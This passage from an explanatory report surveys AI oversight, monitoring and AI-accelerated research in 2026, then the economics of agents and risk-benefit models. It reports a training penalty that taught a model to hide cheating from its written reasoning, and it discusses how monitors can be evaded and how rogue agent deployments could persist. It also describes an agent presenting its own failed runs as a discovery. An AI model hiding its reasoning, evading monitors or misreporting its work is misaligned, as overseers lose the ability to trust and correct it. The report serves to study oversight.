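Evidence from public projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses code review at 224 organisations that publish AI software. People reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI throughout the period. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for much of the gap. Among contributors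 the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, and later dropped below 30%. Agents therefore probably worsened an existing habit of leaving changes unreviewed.

AI-written code can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found more comments but no extra rounds of revision. Reviewers may therefore get through fewer changes a day when AI writes them.

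### When AI checks AI

A second AI system could read every change and pass the suspicious ones to people. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 daily changes are harmful, and the AI reviewer flags 95% of those along with 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 110 changes a day, which the 100 human reviewers could easily read, and would miss about one harmful change every two days. Without the AI reviewer, people reading 2,000 changes at random would miss about eight a day.

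This then relies on the AI reviewer catching 95% of harmful changes. If it caught only 60%, four a day would get through, and the company might not know, because nobody would have read them. A company can measure the rate by planting harmful changes and counting how many the reviewer catches. But the result may not apply to an agent that is trying to get past the reviewer, because it would choose the kinds of changes the reviewer is worst at spotting.

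Adding a second AI reviewer may help less than it seems. Two reviewers that each miss 5% of harmful changes will together miss only 0.25% if their errors are independent, but may miss nearly 5% if they run on the same model and share its blind spots. Anthropic's monitor of Mythos 5 had a related weakness, since it accepted the agent's mistaken belief that its targets were simulated.

METR (2026) found that detection depends on how strong the monitoring model is compared with the agent. A company can use its best model to monitor a weaker one, but it has nothing stronger to monitor its best model. It can use a copy of that model, which has the same blind spots, or a weaker model with help from people and extra information. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from its models. The review may have caught errors, but it is not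 independent evidence.

### What a model writes while it works

Many monitors rely on the reasoning that models write before they act. A person who doesn't understand a complicated program may still understand a sentence where the agent plans to cheat. The early-2026 assessment summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the most advanced models relied on such reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. The companies also told METR that they hadn't deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable.

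Punishing a model during training for writing about cheating can hide the cheating without stopping it. Google accidentally did something similar in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts could act on the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model's use of words associated with cheating fell by 61% over the run, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

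If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it would have left 11 of them unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the 26%, it would have taken 126 by the end and left 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who tracked only the suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This was a small run and not part of any model that Google sells, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the report also describes a comparable run in which the penalty was not based on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the most likely cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

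Leaving the reasoning alone may not keep it informative forever. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had unusually strong control over what appears in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it didn't exist yet. Having this ability doesn't show that the model uses it to mislead anyone. The falsified records in the Hugging Face attack are a more direct reason not to rely on a single kind of evidence.

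### Could people still stop the agents?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the first of its three relevant assessments from 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. According to METR, agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a company's determined effort to shut it down. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but caught many instances of harmful behaviour. It was possible to disable or fool these systems, though METR thought current models would find that very hard.

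This is fairly reassuring about people's ability to intervene once an investigation is under way. But starting one may be harder, since OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for days in July before anyone stopped them. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

In its August risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of that report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made the models safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that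 its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it removed nothing. The company judged its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if a model had severe misalignment that nobody knew about. Its argument depended much more on such misalignment being very unlikely. If the risk is low mainly because models aren't capable enough, it could rise with the next model even if the safeguards stay just as good.

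Shutting down agents can also become too expensive to be practical, even if the agents don't resist. Suppose it costs a company $10 million to switch off its agents for a day, and staff think an alarm has a 5% chance of being real. On a simple calculation of expected costs, the shutdown is worthwhile only if it would prevent at least $200 million of harm if the alarm is real. If the company comes to depend more on its agents and a day without them costs $50 million, the threshold rises to $1 billion. Managers then have a stronger reason to wait for better evidence, even though they can still switch the agents off.

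So far, companies have been willing to accept somewhat slower development. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents to improve safety.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR published its third assessment on 5 November, after studying Anthropic for about 11 weeks. Its researchers examined internal data on models, compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

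The estimate is much less precise than "twice" suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, without that help Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace.

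Readers can't check much of this and have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. The secrecy may be justified, since publishing the details could worsen the problem.

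The finding surprised some people who study the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic had put the speed-up of its research at less than a factor of two in its public risk report, but considered a higher factor plausible in the private version. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

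AI could speed up research on oversight as well as AI development, so faster progress need not leave oversight behind. But it may speed up research on oversight less. The acceleration METR measured is in tasks with clear answers, which a program can grade. Much of AI development consists of tasks like these, such as making a program run faster or raising a test score. Oversight often lacks a clear answer to check against. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that a good score may only mean that a model learned in training to do well on the test.

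Oversight could fall behind development even if both use the same AI, because people may have to do a larger share of the oversight work themselves. Suppose AI does some of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed. If people must still do 20% of the work of developing models, development takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If they must do 50% of the work of overseeing those models, oversight takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The gap widens further if better models then reduce the share of development that needs people.

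METR understood in November that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

The tests meant to give warning are also falling behind. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, even with 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also considered the abilities relevant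 to AI R&D harder to measure.

### What could narrow the gap

Computers can check some work without a human having to read it. OpenAI's agents produced a proof about fluid flow that a computer could check line by line, so mathematicians could trust the result before they understood the argument. People still had to make sure the computer was checking the right statement. Computer checking works well for mathematics and some software, but nobody can write a complete definition of a trustworthy business plan or a harmless agent.

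Companies can also reduce the number of decisions that need checking. An agent that can only propose payments below $50 needs less supervision than one with full access to a bank account. Human reviewers could focus on changes to passwords, safety monitors and customer data, and leave minor changes, such as the colour of a button, to an AI reviewer. In the example of 10,000 daily changes, the 100 human reviewers could read every important change if no more than a fifth were important. But a person or an AI system has to sort the changes, and no human would read a harmful one that was wrongly sorted as minor.

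A reviewer can also read a change without understanding the research it belongs to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes auditing whether people still understand what automated research produces. A team that failed such an audit would know, before anything went wrong, that it had fallen behind. It would then have to slow down or learn what it had missed, and a company in a race is reluctant to do either.

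Outside evaluators could check whether human oversight is keeping pace. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving six METR staff roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, which removes one weakness of the October review. This may also have been a lesson from an earlier dispute. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its low estimate of the risk from automated research, partly because the argument relied on a small staff survey.

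Six people, like everyone else, can't read everything that thousands of agents do. They can still ask how often monitors fail, see the examples the company leaves out of public reports, and notice when its public estimates differ from its private ones. Cotra thinks talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify.

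Slower development would give people time to work out what those claims should be. In the earlier calculation, AI made development 3.6 times as fast and oversight 1.8 times as fast, so halving the pace of development would bring the two level. Slowing development would help only if companies kept working on oversight at full speed.

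## How much of the productivity future has arrived?

Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits, so the size of those benefits matters. Agents have greatly sped up some tasks, especially writing code, but only a small part of that gain has reached the people who use the software. The clearest effect in the national figures so far is companies' spending on data centres.

### From a faster task to a richer country

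A productivity gain on a single task has to pass through the job, the firm and the sector before it reaches the whole economy, and some of it usually disappears on the way. The table shows an invented example.

| Level | What happens | Working time saved at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An agent cuts a weekly task from ten hours to two | 80% |
| Job | The task used to fill ten hours of a 40-hour week | 20% |
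| Firm | Half of the saved time goes on checking and repairing the agent's work | 10% |
| Sector | A quarter of the sector's firms use the agent | 2.5% |
| Country | The sector employs a tenth of the workforce | 0.25% |

Even the last 0.25% makes the country richer only if people use the time they save to produce something that others want. A worker who finishes early and then waits two days for a manager's approval produces nothing extra. The losses can shrink as more firms adopt agents and find more uses for them. The arithmetic also leaves out products that nobody could have made before.

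A realistic figure for AI adoption is 25% of US workplaces, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports from a Census Bureau survey in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The survey counts any business use, so a shop that asks a chatbot to polish its adverts counts as much as a firm that runs a hundred agents. Agents spread more slowly than chatbots, even among people who could easily use them. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 81% of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code.

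AI sometimes saves one worker time by creating work for another. Scientific American reports that engineers end up helping colleagues who have built incomplete software with AI, and that the main developers of some open-source projects lose time to poor AI-written submissions.

### What happened to the extra code

The chain is easiest to observe in software, because programmers leave a record at almost every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when far fewer people could have been using such tools without the researchers knowing.

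The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task independently and return finished changes. The table shows the combined effect of all three about half a year after adoption.

| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
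| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do between the two, such as reviewing changes, fitting them together and deciding what to publish. More code is of little use without more of that work. If the amount of code rises by a factor *A* while people's effort at the next stage stays the same, output at that stage rises by a factor of

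[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly output responds to a small increase in code, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose θ is 0.5, so that 1% more code adds 0.5% to output. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only about the same amount.

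The gap between the 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases is slightly exaggerated. The commits include those written by the most independent agents, but the figure for releases doesn't count their contribution, because they can't publish a release themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases. The average also combines tools with very different results. Among agents that work alongside a developer, releases rose by about 29% for users of Anthropic's Claude Code and hardly at all for users of the GitHub and OpenAI tools, though different kinds of programmer may have chosen each tool.

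Programmers might also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues tested this with Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. That is far below the 109% increase for agents that work alongside a developer, so busy periods can explain only a small part of the effect on commits. Release counts can miss productivity gains, because a team that publishes once a month may put more into each release.

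The gain shrinks again between the developer and the customer. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, although most had more new apps. A growing share of those apps failed to find even a modest audience. They may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't show which. The figures also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for some of the missing benefit. In a study cited by Demirer and colleagues, Reimers and Waldfogel found a similar pattern in books, where language models tripled the number of new titles on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

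### A large gain and a loss

Individual studies of real work disagree even about whether AI raises or lowers productivity. The company that ordered its developers to double their output got twice as many pull requests from each of them. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* describes a 2025 METR trial with the opposite result. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. With AI they took 19% longer and finished about 16% fewer tasks an hour, yet they believed they had been 20% faster.

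METR assigned AI use at random, so its trial is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of people who chose whether to use AI. But the trial had only 16 participants, who used tools from early 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of Claude Code's first users rose sharply once a stronger model, Opus 4.5, became available late that year. They also found that agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active programmers and 62% among the most active. One would expect the smallest benefit in a trial of experts using early tools, so METR's 19% figure is now mostly of historical interest.

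The developers' mistaken belief about their own speed matters more today. If experts can think they are working faster when they are actually slower, surveys that ask workers how many hours AI saves them aren't reliable evidence of productivity.

### Work that nearly passes

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its staff, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

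That score doesn't mean the models could take over 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it, so a person still had to find and correct the faults. The models may also have earned their marks on the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

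The next round included newer models, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any firm that wants one model to approve another's work.

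"None on any task" is less conclusive than it sounds, because the test leaves out tasks that AI can already do. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Freelance work has a similar threshold, because a client either accepts a project or doesn't. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which agents attempt real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional. When the index began, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Better models and better harnesses both contributed to this sixfold rise. About five projects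 in six were still not good enough for a client.

### Layoffs and building sites

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg explains that the count includes only announced cuts that the company attributed to AI. It omits jobs that disappear because a firm stops hiring or doesn't replace people who leave. The count could also be too high, since a company in trouble may blame AI for cuts caused by falling sales, and some companies cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI does the work.

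Goldman estimated, using its own model, that affected industries were losing a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. The losses are concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology sector. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that by late October Goldman also saw effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services. But announced job cuts attributed to AI fell steeply, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

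A low count of layoffs from automation in the autumn may not last. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports a forecast by Goldman economist Joseph Briggs, who found that companies have historically saved such layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, the count will stay low until the next recession and then rise quickly, regardless of what agents learn to do in the meantime.

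Young people seem to lose out mainly because firms hire fewer of them. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites a Stanford study that put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over fare worst after a layoff, with job searches about five weeks longer.

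Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend implies. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give AI's lasting effect on employment. Investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, equal to 2.1% of US national output. Apart from its imported equipment, a new data centre counts towards national output before anyone has done useful work with it. Lichtenberg concludes that, for now, AI looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution.

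None of these figures measures wages or output per hour, which would have to rise before anyone could say that agents had made a country richer. Job losses are a poor substitute for those measures. A firm becomes more productive whether it produces the same amount with fewer people or twice as much with the same staff, but Goldman's count includes only the first case. Wilkins mentions an analysis by the software company ActivTrak in which AI users worked 90 minutes a day longer than other employees. This is weak evidence that AI creates work, because busy people may be more likely to use it.

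In 1987 the economist Robert Solow noted a similar gap between heavy spending on computers and slow productivity growth. US productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, after firms had reorganised around computers. That is a reason not to dismiss agents based on their first few years, though one precedent doesn't prove it will happen again.

### Do organisations set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected a delay of this kind. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world through people and institutions. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and trained their workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take at least as long to spread through fields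 where mistakes endanger people. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

Their argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns readers not to see a disappointing new model as support for the argument. Even if a model is brilliant, a hospital still has to test it, buy it and change its routines, which takes time. If they are right, governments, schools and workers have years to notice problems and respond.

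Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, when they announced a research organisation to study these bottlenecks. They call AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on what models can do. They also want serious institutional reforms and regard resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected defence.

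Critics reply that agents could replace the people who cause the delay. Kapoor and colleagues say that many AI chief executives hold this rival view, in which superintelligence removes the bottlenecks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because readers would like it to be true, though it could still be right.

The critics have a better argument in the coding data. Each generation of tools has taken over later stages of the work. Autocomplete only helped people type, whereas the most independent agents open pull requests themselves, so they raised pull requests by 72% and commits by just 34%. If the next generation could also review changes and publish releases, the delay that Demirer and colleagues measured would largely disappear. A new firm built around such agents wouldn't have to retrain anybody, and older firms would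 have to copy it or lose customers.

Some delays aren't caused by slow workers. A drug trial has to wait to see whether patients recover, and customers have limited time to try new apps. People create other delays on purpose, for example by giving regulators the power to refuse a licence. Agents can't remove these deliberate delays by working faster, though companies that want to use agents can lobby against them.

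The modest gains of 2026 fit both views. Suppose a job has ten steps of an hour each, and agents do nine of them almost instantly. Each job still takes an hour of a person's time, however many agents are added. If agents then learn the last step, that hour disappears at once, and someone who had watched the gains level off would have had no warning. A more informative sign would be whether firms that let agents take over review and approval are pulling ahead of those that don't.

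Slow adoption also delays some dangers more than others. It delays job losses, because a job can't disappear until an employer changes how the work is done. It offers little protection against an agent that breaks into a computer and copies itself, because that takes only one capable agent and one vulnerable machine. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while most US workplaces were still not using AI. The companies that build agents also use them early and heavily, so organisational delay is probably weakest where people develop the next models.

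### The hours spent checking

Review is both a bottleneck and a form of oversight. In the model Demirer and colleagues use, the useful work a developer gets from agents is the smaller of what the agents produce and what the developer has time to review. A developer who has ten hours a week for review and needs half an hour per change can accept only 20 changes, even if agents produce 200. At three minutes per change, the same developer could accept all 200.

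Output rises tenfold whether the agents' work has become clear enough to review in three minutes or the developer has started to skim, and a count of accepted changes can't distinguish the two. The model also treats unreviewed work as worthless unless agents need no review at all, but companies do use unreviewed work, and they get the extra output along with any faults in it.

A simple calculation suggests that people will be more tempted to stop checking agents' work as agents improve. Suppose a person takes ten hours to write a report. An agent can draft it in almost no time. Checking the draft takes three hours and catches every fault, and repairing a faulty draft takes another six.

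| Share of faulty drafts | Human time per report with checking | Extra time saved by not checking | Damage per faulty report below which not checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours' worth of work |
| 5% | 3.3 hours | 3.3 hours | 66 hours' worth of work |

The firm saves four hours by using the poor agent carefully and six more by not checking its work. With the better agent, people spend almost all their remaining time on checks that usually find nothing. A manager who wants to reduce costs therefore has little else to cut, and dropping the checks saves money overall even if a faulty report does five times as much damage as before.

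The manager may be right if the reports are routine and the firm bears all the harm from its mistakes. But the calculation includes only damage to the firm. If a faulty report harms a customer who never finds out, or an agent uses somebody else's password to finish the job, part of the saving comes from shifting harm onto other people. The calculation also assumes that the 5% won't change when a new version of the agent arrives, which nobody can confirm once people stop reading the reports.

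Checking less doesn't always weaken oversight. Epoch handed over part of its chart-making to AI after comparing the results with what it would accept from its own staff, and a bad chart is easy to spot and replace. A company whose reviewers ran out of time could report the same saving without such evidence that the work was good.

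## How are the dangers weighed against the gains?

Researchers have measured only modest gains so far, so the case for building more capable agents depends largely on the gains those agents might bring later. Economists have tried to estimate how large those gains could be and how much danger they would justify.

### The size of the prize

For the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people do their work. In Agent World, AI can also replace people, and companies can run as many agents as their compute allows. Tool World's output is

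*Y* = *K*^*a* (*AL*)^(1 − *a*).

Here *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. The exponent *a*, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, measures how strongly output responds to extra capital. In Agent World, agents add to the workforce:

*Y* = *K*^*a* [*A*(*L* + *wM*)]^(1 − *a*).

*M* is the number of agents, and *w* is the number of human workers whose output one agent can match. Population growth limits *L*, the number of human workers, but *M* grows as companies buy compute, and compute gets cheaper. If agents did as much work as all human workers (*wM* = *L*), total labour would double. With the same capital and technology, output would then rise by 57%, because 2^0.65 is about 1.57.

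Agents would also speed up research, which raises *A*. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, so it takes more and more researchers to keep technology improving at the same rate. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90% more productive. In Agent World, each agent is itself a researcher and does the work of 1 to 20 people.

Many of these values are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of them. On average, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%. By 2045 Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times as large on average. Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2% of the runs, when agents were inefficient and short of compute.

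A minority of runs with explosive growth pulls these averages up. The median gap in growth was 2.6 percentage points. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, Agent World's economy would be about 1.65 times as large as the other after 20 years. That is still a very large gain, and it describes a typical run better than the figure of 3.6.

The best predictor of the gap was how many agents a given amount of compute could run. Much of the gains therefore come from being able to run many copies on little compute, which would also make it easier for an agent to run unauthorised copies of itself.

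Sytsma then estimated how much Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth to make up for the lost output. In total over the whole period, they would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP, with the lower figure for the most cautious decision-maker. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times.

Sytsma considers 1.2 a low threshold when the alternative might be a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost 100 years of today's GDP, forgoing agents until 2045 would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

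The model can't show whether agents would raise the risk by that much, because it assumes that developers have already made them safe. It also assumes that agents can replace workers perfectly, that displaced workers find something else to do without disruption, and that extra output is equally good whoever receives it. The 3.6 is therefore an estimate of the gain if nearly everything goes well, and it can't settle whether to pursue that gain.

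### How much risk is a richer world worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) models an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year that people use it. He calculates how long people should keep using it.

The answer depends on how much well-being people get from extra consumption, which economists describe with a utility function. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a "relative risk aversion" of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

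Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. Use of the AI should stop when the multiple reaches ten, because a 1% chance of losing a year of life then cancels out the gain from 10% growth.

With logarithmic utility, people would run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total extinction risk of about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have accepted a total risk of about 4%. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should never start under either assumption, because 2% of six years' consumption is 12% of one year's consumption, more than the 10% they would gain.

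Jones made up both risk figures, so a second version of the model calculates the highest chance of extinction that the benefits would justify, instead of starting from an assumed risk. In this version, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI.

| What AI brings if it succeeds | Nearly logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
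| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Unlimited wealth hardly changes the answer for cautious people because their well-being has a ceiling. Longer lives change it greatly, since extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. But halving the death rate in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which is an enormous assumption. If specialised medical tools could provide much of that benefit, longer life would also be a weaker reason to accept the risks of autonomous agents.

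### A break-even example

A simpler calculation applies Jones's method to RAND's average result. It sets present consumption at 1 and the value of present life at 6 units. If consumption rises to *c*, life is worth 6 + ln *c* with logarithmic utility, and 7 − 1/*c* with a risk aversion of 2. Losing everything has a value of zero.

Suppose agents would make everyone 3.6 times richer at once but have a probability *p* of destroying everything. The gamble breaks even when (1 − *p*) times the value of the richer life equals 6, the value of life at today's income. With logarithmic utility, the richer life is worth 7.28, so the break-even *p* is 1 − 6/7.28, or about 18%. With a risk aversion of 2, it is worth 6.72, and the break-even *p* is about 11%.

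| Rise in consumption | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65-fold (RAND's median growth rates) | 8% | 6% |
| 3.6-fold (RAND's average) | 18% | 11% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certainty | 14% |

Even when the risk is below the break-even point, waiting might be better than going ahead at once. Suppose the risk is 10% now but would fall to 5% after five years of safety work. With logarithmic utility, going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 7.28 = 6.55 units a year, compared with 6 for never going ahead. Waiting is better than either over 40 years, because five years at 6 units and 35 at 0.95 × 7.28 = 6.92 average 6.80. Jones notes that his paper leaves out the option of waiting. An online extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, includes pauses, which are worthwhile in some cases when the corrected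 code is run.

The example also leaves out future generations. If consumption grew by 2% a year without agents, people would be 3.6 times richer in about 65 years anyway. Agents would bring that wealth forward, whereas extinction would prevent all later generations from living. In Jones's model with unlimited consumption and a risk aversion of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 91%, because later generations would live longer.

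The people who bear the risk may also differ from those who gain. With a risk aversion of 2, someone with half the average consumption would accept a 22% risk for a 3.6-fold rise, while someone with five times the average would accept only 2%. Jones similarly expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble on much higher living standards. But poorer people may never get that rise if most of the gain goes to the companies that own the agents. People in countries that gain nothing would still face the chance of extinction, without having been asked.

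Even with better numbers, the example would fit some of the dangers poorly, because it isn't obvious what value to assign to a future in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important.

### Build quickly, or wait and learn?

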